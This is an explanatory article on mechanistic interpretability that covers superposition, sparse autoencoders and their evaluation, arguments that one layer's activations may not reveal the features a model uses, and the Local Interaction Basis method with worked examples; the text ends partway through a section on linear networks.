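# Transcoders, End-to-End Sparse Autoencoders and Joint Activation-Gradient PCA: Finding Features from a Model's Computation

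## Features, activations and the standard ways of decomposing one layer

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. For each input, a network has a vector of numbers at each layer, called that layer's activation. Features are the basic elements that researchers hope to find in an activation. Each is a direction or unit that stands for something, such as "this text is in French". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three steps, which are breaking a network into parts, guessing what each part does, and testing the guess. The second and third steps depend on having broken the network into the right parts.

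Most methods for that first step use only the activations of a single layer. They find features of the activations, which explain the statistics of those vectors. These may not be features of the model, which are units that the model's own later computation uses. Three newer methods (joint activation-gradient PCA, end-to-end sparse autoencoders and transcoders) modify older tools to include information about the computation, with the aim of finding features of the model.

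### The transformer and its residual stream

A transformer language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each token it outputs a probability for every possible next token. It starts by mapping each token to a vector, its embedding. A stack of layers then updates that vector, and each layer has two sublayers. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers in the middle are the MLP's neurons. If $x$ is one token's vector on entering a layer, the layer computes

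$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{attention output}, \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}}).$$

Both sublayers add their outputs to the vector, so at any depth it equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier sublayers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this running sum, the residual stream, as a communication channel. Each sublayer reads from it through a linear projection and writes to it by addition. After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. In GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that much of this research uses, the stream is 768 numbers wide.

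### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Most neurons are poor units to study because they have no single meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer transformer that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The coordinates of the residual stream are even less suitable, because rotating the whole stream, and rotating every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, would give entirely different coordinates without changing the model's behaviour.

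The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. The overlap causes interference, because an active feature also produces a small activation along every direction that overlaps with its own. If features are sparse (rarely active), two are rarely active at once, so there is little interference. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. With dense features, it stored only the two most important, at right angles. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon.

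*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an even smaller example of how a network can read such features back. Two features, each 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0, are stored in the single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. The ReLU function keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero, so $\text{ReLU}(h)$ returns $f_1$ and $\text{ReLU}(-h)$ returns $f_2$, except when both features are 1 and cancel. At $p = 0.05$, this decoder explains about 95% of each feature's variance, while the best linear decoder explains at most 50%, however rare the features are.

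However, neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. If two features lie at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons, both neurons respond to both features even though the features don't overlap. Bricken and colleagues describe another way this can happen. Suppose one on-off neuron must represent four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. The prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours the neuron that fires for two.

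### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for directions instead of neurons. The analyst collects $n$ activation vectors $a$ from one layer, subtracts their mean $\mu$, and computes the covariance matrix

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum (a-\mu)(a-\mu)^\top .$$

The principal components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix $C$, the directions $v_i$ for which $C v_i = \lambda_i v_i$. They are perpendicular, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the activations along $v_i$. Keeping the $k$ components with the largest eigenvalues gives the smallest squared error of any $k$-dimensional linear reconstruction.

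PCA takes little compute and has a unique answer as long as no two eigenvalues are equal. But it can never return more directions than the layer has dimensions, so it must miss features under superposition. This limit is a major reason researchers moved on to sparse dictionaries.

### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network with one hidden layer, usually much wider than the activation it takes in. Each hidden unit is a latent. The encoder computes how active the latents are, and the decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of one direction $d_i$ per latent:

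$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_e a + b_e), \qquad \hat a = \sum_i z_i d_i + b_d .$$

Training adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\lVert a - \hat a \rVert_2^2 + \phi \sum_i |z_i| .$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which pushes most latents to zero, and the coefficient $\phi$ sets its strength. The directions $d_i$ have length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every $z_i$ and lengthening every $d_i$.

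For a worked example, take activations with two dimensions and an SAE with three latents, whose directions are $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (-0.6, -0.8)$. Let the encoder use the same three directions with a bias of $-0.5$ each, and set the decoder bias to zero. The activation $a = (3, 0.4)$ gives

- latent 1: $3 - 0.5 = 2.5$
- latent 2: $0.4 - 0.5 = -0.1$, which the ReLU sets to 0
- latent 3: $-2.12 - 0.5 = -2.62$, which the ReLU also sets to 0

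The decoder returns $2.5\,d_1 = (2.5, 0)$. The squared error is $0.5^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.41$, and with $\phi = 0.1$ the penalty adds $0.25$, for a loss of $0.66$. One of the three latents reconstructs most of the vector, but the small second coordinate is lost and the large first coordinate is too small by $0.5$. Real SAEs also produce reconstructions that are too small, because the penalty is lower for smaller latent values. This effect is called shrinkage or feature suppression.

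If features 1 and 3 are both present with strength 2, then $a = 2d_1 + 2d_3 = (0.8, -1.6)$. Because the two directions point partly against each other, the encoder returns only 0.3 for each of the two corresponding latents. This effect is called interference, and it is why the method relies on features being sparse.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs of this kind on the residual streams of small Pythia models. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a 512-neuron MLP layer into as many as 131,072 latents. The loss doesn't measure what the network does with the activation afterwards, so, as Bricken and colleagues note, a latent's downstream effects can serve as a kind of validation. An SAE trained only to reconstruct its own layer is called a local SAE.

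### How researchers score a dictionary

L0 is the average number of latents active on one token, and lower is better if all else is equal. Another measure is the number of live latents, which are those that fire at least once on a large sample of text. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) uses a sample of 500,000 tokens. One of the paper's local SAEs, on layer 6 of GPT-2 small, started training with 46,080 latents and ended with about 26,000 live ones and an L0 of 69.4.

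To measure how much of the model's performance an SAE preserves, researchers replace the real activation with the SAE's output and run the rest of the network. Cross-entropy loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the cross-entropy loss increase is the amount the replacement adds to this average. The SAE just described raised GPT-2 small's loss of 3.139 by 0.145, which means the probability of the correct token fell by about 13%, as a geometric average. A small increase in loss can correspond to a large drop in capability. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which inserting a dictionary of 16 million latents into GPT-4 raised its loss to that of a model with a tenth of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

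KL divergence, $\sum_i p_i \log (p_i / q_i)$, compares two whole probability distributions and is zero only when they are identical. It is a stricter test than average loss, because a swap can improve some predictions and worsen others while leaving the average loss unchanged. Both measures test output faithfulness (whether the outputs agree), which is a separate claim from mechanistic faithfulness (whether the steps that produce the outputs agree). On the six-level scale that Shi and colleagues propose for claims about features, a substitute that preserves behaviour reaches level four, and an account that predicts the results of new interventions reaches level six.

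Automated interpretability scores are meant to measure whether a person could understand a latent. A language model reads passages where the latent fires and writes a short description. A model then uses the description to predict the latent's activity on other passages, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Cunningham and colleagues list the first five latents of one dictionary, including one described as "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'", which scored 0.55, and one described as "actions performed by a subject or object", which scored −0.11. On average, their SAE latents scored clearly higher than PCA directions and neurons in early layers, but barely higher in the last layer.

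People often trust these scores too much. The usual procedure uses only the text that activates a latent, not the latent's effect on the output, so it works better for latents that detect words than for latents that prepare a prediction. More seriously, Shi and colleagues report a 2026 experiment in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

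### Jacobians, attributions and ablations

We need derivatives or interventions to measure what a network does with an activation. The Jacobian from one layer to a later one is the matrix of derivatives $J_{ij} = \partial b_i / \partial a_j$, where $a$ is the earlier activation and $b$ the later one. Each entry $J_{ij}$ is the rate at which $b_i$ changes in response to a small change in $a_j$.

An attribution estimates how much a unit contributed to a later quantity on a particular input by multiplying the unit's activation by the gradient of that quantity with respect to that activation. An ablation replaces the unit's activation with zero or, in a resample ablation, with its value on a different input, and runs the network again. When Cunningham and colleagues ablated a latent that fires on apostrophes, the logit for "s" fell most, as expected if the model uses that latent to complete words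 like "let's".

Attribution and ablation can disagree. Suppose a later unit computes $y = \text{ReLU}(2z - 1)$. At $z = 1$ the output is 1 and the gradient is 2, so the attribution is 2, but ablating $z$ to zero lowers the output by only 1. At $z = 0.4$ the gradient is zero, and so is the attribution. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that an attribution through an MLP therefore holds for one input and may not hold for another.

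### Feature splitting

A larger SAE trained on the same layer often has several narrower latents in place of one latent from a smaller SAE, which is called feature splitting. For example, the local SAE on layer 6 of GPT-2 small had separate latents for "by" in "goes by", "led by", "stop by", "killed by" and "Directed by".

Splitting can lower the loss in two ways. First, it can reduce reconstruction error. Activations for "by" differ a little from context to context, and a separate direction for each context fits them more closely. Second, it can reduce the L1 penalty. Suppose two features at right angles often occur together, each with strength 1. Representing them with two latents gives a penalty of $2\phi$, while one latent pointing along their sum reconstructs the same vector with a penalty of $\sqrt 2\,\phi \approx 1.41\phi$. A dictionary with spare capacity can therefore lower its loss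 by adding the combined latent, and in the limit it could give every data point its own latent. Researchers dispute whether splitting is a defect, since the narrow latents might be real features that a small dictionary had merged.

Squared error weights a distinction by its size in the activations, regardless of its effect on the output. Braun and colleagues found a clear example before layer 10 of GPT-2 small, where the direction of greatest variance is almost exactly the direction of the huge activations at the first token of a text. When they resampled the component along this direction from other inputs at all other positions, the model's output changed by a KL divergence of only 0.01, less than for any other of the top 30 principal components. The local SAE still reproduced that component faithfully, and a cluster of 593 of its latents pointed partly away from the direction.

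Joint activation-gradient PCA uses the derivatives of the next layer as well as the activation covariance. End-to-end SAE training replaces the activation with the SAE's reconstruction and penalises any resulting change in the model's final output. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP's output from its input.

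## Why one layer's activations may not reveal the features a model uses

A layer's activations depend only on the input text and the weights up to that layer. Suppose two networks share their first six layers but have different weights after that. PCA or a local SAE on layer 6 would return the same directions for both, even if their later layers use different ones. So no method that uses only one layer's activations can find the right features for every possible network. It might still find them in the networks people actually train, because training adjusts the early and late weights together.

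Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, think such methods will probably fail on trained networks too. They suggest two definitions to make this claim more precise. Features of the activations are the parts of the decomposition that describes each layer's activations in the fewest bits. Features of the model are the parts of the decomposition that gives the simplest causal graph of the whole network. Each feature is a node in this graph, and an edge joins two nodes if the earlier one helps compute the later one. The ideal graph has few edges and splits into modules that do different jobs.

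Nobody can search through every possible decomposition, so these definitions are more useful for thought experiments than for measurement. Chughtai and Bushnaq give four cases in which the two kinds of feature differ.

### Patterns in the data that the network ignores

Suppose a network computes $\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(y)$ from two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and every point in the data happens to lie on a curve such as $y = \sin 5x$. An SAE trained on the network's activations could learn one latent for each stretch of the curve, and a researcher might conclude that the network computes position along it. But the network only applies ReLU to each number separately and adds the results. If the researcher ran it on points from all over the plane, the curve would disappear from the activations, even though the weights hadn't changed.

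Text contains far more statistical relationships than a language model can learn to use, and the unused ones can still show up in its activations. Fully describing the activations could therefore be harder than fully describing the model. A description of the activations also depends on which text the researcher chose. Chughtai and Bushnaq report that the latents an SAE finds vary a lot with its training data, and Sharkey and colleagues list this as a problem for sparse dictionaries in general.

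This case shows that a model doesn't necessarily use every pattern in its activations, but it doesn't show how common unused patterns are. They may be fairly rare in language models, because almost any correlation in text helps a little with predicting the next token, so training rewards a model for learning it.

### A dictionary with the wrong spacing

If the activations lie on a curve in a ten-dimensional space, an SAE with 500 latents can approximate the curve well by having each latent cover a short segment. SAEs trained on the input to GPT-2 small's first layer learn a set of latents like this for a token's position in the text.

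Suppose the later layers use only 100 directions, and 60 of them cover one tenth of the curve, where small differences matter most to the output. If the SAE spreads its 500 latents evenly, it has 50 in that tenth and 450 elsewhere, where the model uses only 40 directions. The SAE is then too coarse in that tenth and about eleven times too fine in the rest. Changing the SAE's size wouldn't fix this, because the right spacing depends on what the later layers do.

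So a low reconstruction error doesn't show that a dictionary's features match the model's. In *StefanHex's Shortform*, Stefan Heimersheim raises the related worry that SAEs may only be clustering the dataset. He had previously thought their ability to compress 512 dimensions into about 100 active latents was good evidence for sparse features. One reader who tried to reproduce his clustering results on a Pythia model could explain only 60% of the variance, so it's unclear how well clustering alone does.

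The example assumes that the model has a definite list of 100 directions. But a smooth curve has no natural division into parts, and the later layers might use position along it as a continuous quantity, in which case neither dictionary would be right.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that reconstruction doesn't determine a unique dictionary in real models either. In some models, a few huge activations put up to 99.9% of the variance along the first principal component. More than one set of sparse latents can reconstruct that component, so each training run learns a different set. On average, 47 of the 50 most important latents in one run had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. One dictionary missed 33% of the variance outside the first component but still explained 99.96% of the total variance,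 because the variance outside that component was only about 0.12% of the total.

Their solution uses nothing from later layers. They remove the first component, train the SAE on what remains, and add the component back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 latents that two runs had in common from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. At the same sparsity, the new SAEs also damaged the model's performance up to 44% less. So researchers can fix at least some failures of single-layer methods with better single-layer methods. But agreement between two runs doesn't show that the model uses the latents they share.

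### Colour and shape

Suppose a layer represents four objects: a red square, a blue square, a red circle and a blue circle. Later layers read colour and shape separately. The directions for red, blue, square and circle have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Each object's activation is the sum of its colour direction and its shape direction, so the activation for a red square is the red direction plus the square direction.

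An SAE with four latents can represent this in two ways. It can have separate latents for red, blue, square and circle, with two active at strength 1 on every input. Or it can have a composed latent for each object, with one active at strength 1.41 on every input. Both codes reconstruct the data perfectly, but the composed code has the lower sparsity penalty, as with the combined latents in feature splitting.

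The table compares the two codes and adds a larger example with ten colours and ten shapes. The last column gives the number of edges to the next layer, assuming that layer has one unit per colour and one per shape.

| Objects | Code | Latents | L0 | L1 | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 colours, 2 shapes | separate | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 colours, 2 shapes | composed | 4 | 1 | 1.41 | 8 |
| 10 colours, 10 shapes | separate | 20 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
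| 10 colours, 10 shapes | composed | 100 | 1 | 1.41 | 200 |

The SAE's loss is lower with the composed code, while the causal graph is simpler with the separate code. If the next layer instead had one unit for each of the four objects, the composed code would need 4 edges and the separate code would need 8. The activations would be identical in both networks, so we can't tell from them which code matches the model.

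Chughtai and Bushnaq also say that the composed code has a shorter description, but this depends on how one counts the bits. Naming one active latent out of four takes 2 bits, and naming two out of four takes about 2.6 bits. But recording one colour and one shape takes one bit each, which is also 2 bits.

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) cites a 2024 post titled "Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models", so the effect isn't purely hypothetical. But SAE training doesn't always favour composed latents. Suppose three colours and three shapes are present at once. The separate code has six active latents. A composed code with a latent for every colour-shape pair, each firing whenever both its parts are present, has nine. Minimising L0 would then favour the separate code. An L1 penalty would still favour the composed one,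 because its nine latents have a strength of only 0.47 each, for a total of 4.24, against 6 for the separate code.

Limiting the number of latents also makes an SAE less likely to learn a separate latent for each combination of features. For example, a model might draw animals from fifty numbers, such as size, furriness and tail length. A large SAE might learn latents for "giraffe" and "elephant" and miss the fifty numbers. This would be misleading, because setting those numbers by hand could make the model draw a unicorn, for which the SAE has no latent. However, a language model performs a huge number of tasks, only a few at a time. An SAE that has to cover all of them may not have room for a thousand animal latents, and representing the animals with fifty shared latents would take up far less of its dictionary.

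### Ten neurons that compute a square

The last case involves directions that exist only because the network needed several neurons to compute one thing. Let an MLP with ten ReLU neurons approximate $x^2$ for $x$ between $-5$ and $5$:

$$y = \sum_{j=0}^{4} c_j \left[\text{ReLU}(x-j) + \text{ReLU}(-x-j)\right], \qquad c_0 = 1,\quad c_1 = c_2 = c_3 = c_4 = 2 .$$

At $x = 3$, three neurons are active, with values 3, 2 and 1, and the output is $3 + 4 + 2 = 9$. The formula is exact at whole numbers and off by at most 0.25 between them.

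The ten activations form a vector $h$, and the output is $v \cdot h$, where $v$ is the list of output weights. The output depends only on the component of $h$ along $v$, so it doesn't change if $h$ moves along any of the nine directions perpendicular to $v$.

PCA doesn't find $v$. If $x$ is spread evenly over the range, the first principal component explains 72% of the variance. It contrasts the neurons that fire for positive $x$ with those that fire for negative $x$, so it mostly tracks the sign and size of $x$. Because $v$ has the same weights on both groups, it is perpendicular to this component, and deleting the component has no effect on the output. The second component is closer, but its cosine similarity with $v$ is only about 0.80. An SAE would probably miss $v$ as well, since nothing in the distribution of $h$ distinguishes it from other directions. However, the gradient of $y$ with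 respect to $h$ is $v$ on every input.

It's easy to find $v$ from the output weights in this example because the network has only one output. Chughtai and Bushnaq therefore extend the example to an MLP with 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 such functions, each using ten neurons, and writes the results to a residual stream with 10,000 dimensions. Each neuron then takes part in 20 functions on average, and the functions' ten-dimensional subspaces must overlap. Later layers might read only one direction from each subspace. An SAE would return many other directions, and these could look meaningful because each would tend to fire on inputs related to one of the functions. The problem would appear only when someone tried to work out how these directions affect the next layer.

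This shows that a latent can have a sensible description and still be a by-product of the computation. It's an open question how many latents in real dictionaries are like this. One commenter tentatively concluded from the evidence so far that by-products don't overwhelm real SAEs.

### Objections and replies

Jake Mendel, in *All of jake_mendel's Comments + Replies*, points out that a researcher could discover the colour-and-shape structure without looking at later layers, because the four activations visibly split into two independent parts. Bushnaq replies that this doesn't show whether the model uses the split. Mendel also describes a range of views about single-layer methods. The most optimistic is that good assumptions about sparsity and structure recover most of the model's features, and later layers are needed only for odd cases. The most pessimistic is that any decomposition of a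 single layer is actively misleading. In between, single-layer methods might find features that differ from the model's in simple ways, and researchers could correct them afterwards by merging some and discarding others. Most current work depends on something like this middle view. Mendel doesn't think the four cases refute it, and Bushnaq agrees that the argument isn't decisive.

Another objection is that researchers can test a feature after finding it. If changing a latent changes the output in the expected way, the model presumably uses that feature. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) cites the causal effects of SAE features as a sign that they capture real computational structure. Such tests can rule out some features, like the first principal component in the $x^2$ example, but they are bad at telling the right direction from a nearby one. Moving $h$ along the second component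 has 80% of the effect of an equal move along $v$, so the second component would probably pass. Mendel adds that a feature may affect the output only because it changes something else that the model uses.

Other commenters doubt that it matters whether we find exactly the model's own units. They argue that if an SAE has latents for "red square" and "red circle", we can add up their effects to get the effect of red without losing anything. They also think it would be very valuable to know which concepts a model represents, even without knowing how it divides them up. The reply is that the same defence would work for individual neurons, which contain all the information in the layer with no reconstruction error. One could in principle work out everything else from the later computation, but a decomposition is supposed to do that work.

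I think this reply shows that something is lost, but not that SAEs are useless. A person can learn something from a "red square" latent that they usually can't learn from a raw neuron. The composed latent is enough for checking whether a model has detected a red square, but predicting what the model will do with a red triangle requires knowing that it handles colour separately from shape.

Another commenter argues that we shouldn't remove the data from the analysis entirely, because the same weights could be safe when they sort one kind of input and dangerous when they sort another. We therefore need to know what the inputs mean as well as what the network does with them.

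Sharkey and colleagues make the same basic criticism as Chughtai and Bushnaq, that sparse dictionary learning decomposes activations rather than the mechanisms that produce and use them. This isn't independent support, since Chughtai and Bushnaq both co-authored the paper. The paper also warns that sparsity may be a poor proxy for what researchers want.

### Evidence from perturbing real models

Some later experiments try to measure directly whether a model's output is especially sensitive to changes along a given direction. They rely on the fact that a small random change to a language model's activations has surprisingly little effect on its output. *Finding features in transformers* compares random changes with changes along contrastive directions, which are differences between the average activations on two kinds of text, such as English and Mandarin. In Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-1.7B,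 changes along contrastive directions affected the output at much smaller sizes than random changes did. Changes along SAE directions mostly had effects similar to those of random changes.

*Evidence for feature specific error correction in LLMs* gives a somewhat better result for SAEs. It pushes the activation along mixtures of two candidate directions and fits the response with an $L_p$ norm, $(|s|^p + |t|^p)^{1/p}$, where $s$ and $t$ are the amounts of each direction. If $p = 2$, only the total length of the push matters, so the two directions aren't special. If $p$ is larger, a mixture has less effect than a push of the same length along either direction alone. The fits for likely features gave a $p$ of about 2.3, at which an equal mixture has the same effect as a push about 4% shorter along one direction. SAE directions also had a $p$ above 2, though lower than contrastive directions,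 while PCA and random directions didn't.

This is some evidence that SAEs find directions closer to the model's features than PCA does, even though both use only one layer's activations. But the effect is small, and no one knows the true features of these models, so the contrastive directions are only a best guess. The method did work in a toy model with known features, where $p$ fell towards 2 as the directions moved away from the true ones. However, searching directly for directions with a high $p$ produces pathological results, so the score can't yet be used to find features. *Francisco Ferreira da Silva's Shortform* reports applying the same method in Qwen3.6-27B to J-lens directions, which Anthropic had proposed. The model didn't appear to treat them as special.

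### Adding information about the computation

Chughtai and Bushnaq suggest three ways forward. Researchers could make better guesses in advance about how models structure their computations, but most current plans for improving those guesses start by decomposing activations. They could decompose the weights instead, an approach that *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) tries to connect to features in the activations. Or they could keep decomposing activations but add information from other layers, as end-to-end SAEs, transcoders and joint activation-gradient PCA do.

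Adding information from other layers doesn't automatically solve the four cases. Suppose an MLP rotates a two-dimensional space in which the data lie on a curve. A transcoder trained to predict the rotated points could still learn one latent for each segment of the curve, although the MLP applies the same rotation everywhere. It could also learn composed latents for colour and shape, for the same reason an SAE does. Chughtai and Bushnaq accept both points. They think transcoders could probably recover the $x^2$ direction, but that standard versions would struggle because they would have to combine many latents to form it. They doubt that the basic version of any public method handles all four cases.

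## Joint activation-gradient PCA: how it is computed

Ordinary PCA measures only how much the activations vary along each direction. Joint activation-gradient PCA also accounts for how strongly later layers respond to a change along that direction. The name comes from Chughtai and Bushnaq's post *activation space interpretability may be doomed*. The main example is the Local Interaction Basis (LIB), which a team at Apollo Research described in two papers. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) gives the theory, and *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) presents the algorithm and test results.

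### Weights that can change without changing the function

Many different settings of a network's weights compute the same function. For example, part of an attention head multiplies by two matrices in a row, and only their product matters, so doubling one and halving the other has no effect. The theory paper calls this degeneracy. Because it makes the individual weights partly arbitrary, the paper's goal is to describe the network in a way that doesn't depend on which of the equivalent settings it has.

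Two kinds of degeneracy matter for LIB. Let $f$ be a layer's activation and let $p = Wf$ be the input to the next layer's nonlinearity. The derivative of the network's $k$-th output with respect to one weight is

$$\frac{\partial\, \text{out}_k}{\partial W_{ij}} = \frac{\partial\, \text{out}_k}{\partial p_i}\, f_j .$$

This is a gradient times an activation, so redundancy in either one makes some weights redundant.

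Suppose $f_3 = f_1 + f_2$ on every input in the training data. Adding the same amount to the weights on $f_1$ and $f_2$ and subtracting it from the weight on $f_3$ leaves $p$ unchanged. This works separately for the weights into each unit in the next layer, so one dependency among the activations leaves as many free parameters as the next layer has units.

Now suppose later layers use only the sum $p_1 + p_2$, so the gradients with respect to $p_1$ and $p_2$ are always equal. Adding some amount to a weight that feeds $p_1$ and subtracting it from the matching weight that feeds $p_2$ leaves the output unchanged. This frees one parameter for each activation in $f$. In general, though, dependent gradients guarantee less than dependent activations do. A small change of this kind has no effect on the output to leading order, but a larger one could alter the gradients.

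Exact dependencies are rare in real networks, so the theory also counts approximate ones, up to a chosen level of error. According to the paper, dependencies that hold on the training data should generally hold on new inputs too, because most training procedures penalise large weights. This pushes weights that don't affect the training outputs towards zero, so the trained network tends to ignore the unused directions.

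To remove both kinds of degeneracy at once, Bushnaq and colleagues use the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of a loss with respect to the weights. The loss is the squared difference between the outputs of the altered network and the original. Each entry of the Hessian is an average, over inputs, of two activations multiplied by two gradients. If activations and gradients are independent, the Hessian factors into a matrix of average activation products and a matrix of average gradient products. A basis that makes both matrices diagonal, and leaves out any direction with a zero eigenvalue in either, then removes both kinds of degeneracy.

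The derivation also assumes that different layers can be treated separately. The paper acknowledges that these are strong assumptions. They come from earlier work on training algorithms, which checked them only in small networks. This basis also doesn't remove a third kind of degeneracy, which comes from ReLU neurons that switch on and off on the same inputs.

### The algorithm

The researcher first picks a series of layers that are close together, such as the residual stream after every attention and MLP sublayer. LIB then works backwards from the last layer, where it only subtracts the mean and rotates to the principal components. In each earlier layer, it does the following.

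1. Subtract the mean $\mu$ and compute the covariance matrix, written as $U^\top D U$. The rows of $U$ are the principal components, and the diagonal matrix $D$ holds their variances.
2. Rotate to the principal components, drop any with almost no variance, and divide each of the others by its standard deviation. This gives $\tilde f = D^{-1/2} U (f - \mu)$. The step is called whitening, and afterwards the activations have variance 1 in every direction.
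3. For each input, compute the Jacobian $J$, with entries $J_{ij} = \partial \hat f^{\,\text{next}}_i / \partial \tilde f_j$, where $\hat f^{\,\text{next}}$ is the vector of LIB features already found for the next layer.
4. Average over inputs to get the second-moment matrix $M = \frac{1}{n} \sum J^\top J$.
5. Find the eigenvectors of $M$ by writing it as $V^\top \Lambda V$. Rotate to them, drop any with an eigenvalue near zero, and multiply each of the others by the square root of its eigenvalue.

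The whole transformation is

$$\hat f = \Lambda^{1/2}\, V\, D^{-1/2}\, U\, (f - \mu).$$

The LIB paper gives the last two factors in both orders. The scaling has to come after the rotation, as it does in the paper's pseudocode, because $\Lambda$ contains the eigenvalue for each eigenvector.

For a unit vector $v$ in the whitened space, $v^\top M v$ is the average squared change in the next layer per unit step along $v$. A unit step in this space is one standard deviation of the activations, so $M$ measures how much the next layer responds to variation of the size that actually occurs. Whitening also makes it possible to diagonalise both the covariance and $M$, because the whitened covariance is the identity matrix and stays so under the rotation to the eigenvectors of $M$.

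After the final scaling, an equal step along any LIB feature changes the next layer by the same amount on average, and a feature's variance is its eigenvalue in $\Lambda$. Features that matter more to later layers therefore have larger values, which give them larger derivatives when LIB moves to the layer before. This is why the recursion runs backwards. LIB also drops any direction that affects only next-layer features it has already dropped.

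The basis is meant for drawing a graph of the network, with LIB features as nodes. Bushnaq and colleagues use integrated gradients to measure the edge from one feature to another in the next layer. This method scales the earlier layer's whole activation from zero to its actual value, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the earlier feature's value. The edge strength is the root mean square of this product over the dataset.

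### A worked example

Suppose a layer has two activations, $x$ and $y$, which are uncorrelated and have mean 0. The variance of $x$ is 9 and the variance of $y$ is 1. The next layer computes a single number,

$$g = 0.1x + 2y .$$

PCA ranks $x$ first, because it has 90% of the variance. But $x$ contributes only $0.1^2 \times 9 = 0.09$ to the variance of $g$, while $y$ contributes $2^2 \times 1 = 4$. Keeping only the first principal component would lose 98% of the variance in what the next layer computes.

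LIB starts by whitening, which gives $\tilde x = x/3$ and $\tilde y = y$. In these coordinates $g = 0.3\tilde x + 2\tilde y$, so the Jacobian is $(0.3,\ 2)$ on every input, and

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.09 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues of $M$ are 4.09 and 0. LIB drops the direction with eigenvalue 0, since moving along it doesn't change $g$. It keeps only the other direction, $(0.3,\ 2)/\sqrt{4.09}$. Projecting onto this direction and multiplying by $\sqrt{4.09}$ gives the feature $0.3\tilde x + 2\tilde y$, which is $g$, the number the next layer computes.

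LIB's result also doesn't depend on how the layer scales its activations. If the layer stored $x' = x/10$ instead of $x$, and the next layer's weight on it were 1 instead of 0.1, the network would compute the same function. But $x'$ would have a variance of only 0.09, so PCA would rank $y$ first, while LIB would still return $g$. The theory paper proves this invariance for every invertible linear change of coordinates in a layer, as long as the next layer's weights change to compensate and no two eigenvalues of $M$ are equal.

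Gradients alone would have been enough here because the next layer computes only one number, but whitening matters when it computes several. Suppose the next layer computes $x$ and $2y$ separately. The squared gradients are 1 for $x$ and 4 for $y$, so gradients alone would rank $y$ first. LIB multiplies each squared gradient by the variance of that variable, which gives 9 for $x$ and 4 for $y$, so it ranks $x$ first. If the next layer computed $x$ and $5y$ instead, LIB would rank $y$ first, with 25 against 9.

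### The direction in the $x^2$ example

In the ten-neuron $x^2$ network, PCA on the activations $h$ misses the output weights $v$, but the gradient of the output always equals $v$. The second-moment matrix of the gradients is therefore $vv^\top$. Its only nonzero eigenvalue is $\lVert v \rVert^2 = 34$, and the corresponding eigenvector points along $v$. A commenter on Chughtai and Bushnaq's post suggested this solution.

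It works only because the method doesn't subtract the mean gradient. A constant gradient has zero covariance, so ordinary PCA with centring would find nothing. This is why LIB centres the activations but not the Jacobians.

LIB whitens $h$ first and returns a single feature, which equals the output minus its mean. If $x$ is spread evenly between $-5$ and $5$, the eigenvalue is about 55.6, which is the variance of the output.

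This is an easy test, though, because a linear projection immediately follows $h$. Bushnaq and colleagues call PCA's failure at such layers "in some sense trivial", since a researcher could run PCA after the projection instead. They are more interested in cases where the residual stream still contains information that later layers don't use, because PCA then has no simple fix.

### What LIB does in a linear network

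The strongest theoretical result about LIB is for deep linear networks, which only multiply their input by one matrix after another. In these networks, LIB gives every layer the same features, and each feature affects only its counterpart in the next layer.

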